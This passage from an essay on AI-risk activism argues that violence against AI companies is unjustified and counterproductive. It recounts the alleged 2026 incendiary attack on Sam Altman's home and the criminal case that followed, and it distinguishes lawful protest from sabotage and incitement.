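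The second premise would probably be false even if the first were true. Several companies in at least two countries are developing advanced AI, and the leading ones employ thousands of researchers. If someone killed an executive, the board would appoint another. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and did not noticeably slow the development of computers. An attack could also make companies more secretive, make politicians unwilling to meet campaigners and persuade the public that fear of AI is madness. Bostrom lists radicalisation among the ways a campaign for a pause could backfire, because it could make discussion impossible and leave institutions unable to pass sensible safety rules.

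Higher stakes don't help justify an attack if the attacker can't tell whether it would do more good than harm, because they also increase the harm a mistake would do. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, changing its probability by one in a billion would save or lose eight lives on average. If the attack makes extinction more likely, those eight deaths are in addition to anyone the attacker kills.

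Campaigners can also use peaceful methods, such as publishing research, lobbying for laws, going on strike or helping employees report dangerous practices. In 2026 developers paused some of their most advanced work, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI. These steps may well be too small, but they are evidence that peaceful pressure can have some effect. An attacker would need to show that violence could achieve more.

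The fourth premise would be hard to accept even if the others were true. Most philosophers who defend a right to kill in self-defence limit it to killing someone who is responsible for an unjust threat, and only when killing them is necessary to stop it. A security guard or a neighbour bears little or no responsibility for the danger from AI. An executive may bear more, but killing one is not necessary if it would not stop AI development. Philosophers who judge actions only by their results can reject this account of rights, but they would still have to show that the attack would work.

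Violence by governments raises some of the same questions. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would allow member countries to bomb an illegal data centre as a last resort, and people inside might die. But governments would have agreed to the rule in advance, and the accused country would have a chance to explain itself. These safeguards would make force more accountable, but not safe or always justified. A full rollback would require far more force, because it would have to stop billions of people from using tools they need to stay alive.

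### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, who was 20, allegedly acted on reasoning of this kind. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's affidavit, alleges that he travelled from Texas to San Francisco and, early on 10 April, threw a lit incendiary device at property owned by the head of an AI company, whom news reports identify as Sam Altman of OpenAI. The device set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Moreno-Gama then allegedly went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

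The affidavit describes a document that police found on him. One part, about the danger from AI, was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". Another part listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. Its author wrote that if he was going to advocate that others kill, he had to "lead by example". The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) adds that the document contained an appeal for others to join him.

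Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries a sentence of 5 to 20 years, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson. The charges together could bring a sentence of 19 years to life, according to Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026).

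Some reports said that the authorities had labelled the attack domestic terrorism. But the federal prosecutor, Craig Missakian, said only, in a written statement, that his office would treat it as terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, said in April that he has autism and had been in an acute mental health crisis, and she called the case "a property crime, at best", Fox News reported. She also accused prosecutors of bringing more serious charges to please Altman. The San Francisco district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that the evidence supported the charges and that the attack had targeted Altman. Moreno-Gama later pleaded not guilty to the state charges, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

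ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) describes a hearing on 8 July. The court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. Ward said the defence was not seeking this for now. She said he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

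If the allegations are true, the attack shows that fear of extinction can be part of someone's reason for violence, but not that the fear usually leads to violence. Many people believe that AI could kill everyone, and very few of them have attacked anyone. If Ward is right about the psychosis, it may be impossible to say how much the belief contributed to the attack.

Two groups that campaign against advanced AI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, condemned the violence, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. Moreno-Gama had been active on a PauseAI discussion forum two years earlier, but it was unclear what led him from online discussion to the alleged attack. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

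In November 2025, Stop AI, a group whose members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices, announced that one of its founders had assaulted another member and made statements renouncing nonviolence. The group said it had expelled him and had warned the police that he might be a danger to AI company employees.

### Lawful opposition and extremism

The size of the change someone wants is a poor guide to whether they are dangerous. Krueger would dismantle an industry worth trillions of dollars, and Skrbina and Anti-Tech Revolution advocate ending industrial society, yet none of them calls for violence. Someone with a much more modest demand could be an extremist if they threatened an engineer's family to get it.

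Protesters who block a doorway and wait for the police to arrest them are breaking the law, but they do it openly and without violence, and they accept the punishment. Secretly damaging a power line or a data centre is more serious, even if the saboteur doesn't intend to hurt anyone, because hospitals and homes may depend on the same equipment. Publishing executives' home addresses alongside a call to kill them is incitement, whether or not the author attacks anyone.

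Campaigners who warn of extinction can make violence less likely by being honest about how uncertain they are and by saying plainly that violence is wrong and would probably make things worse. They don't have to stop warning people, because if the risk is real, silence could lead to far more deaths than an occasional attack. Governments also have a reason not to treat peaceful opponents as terrorists. The argument for violence depends on the claim that nothing else can work, and closing off lawful ways to oppose AI would make that claim easier to believe.
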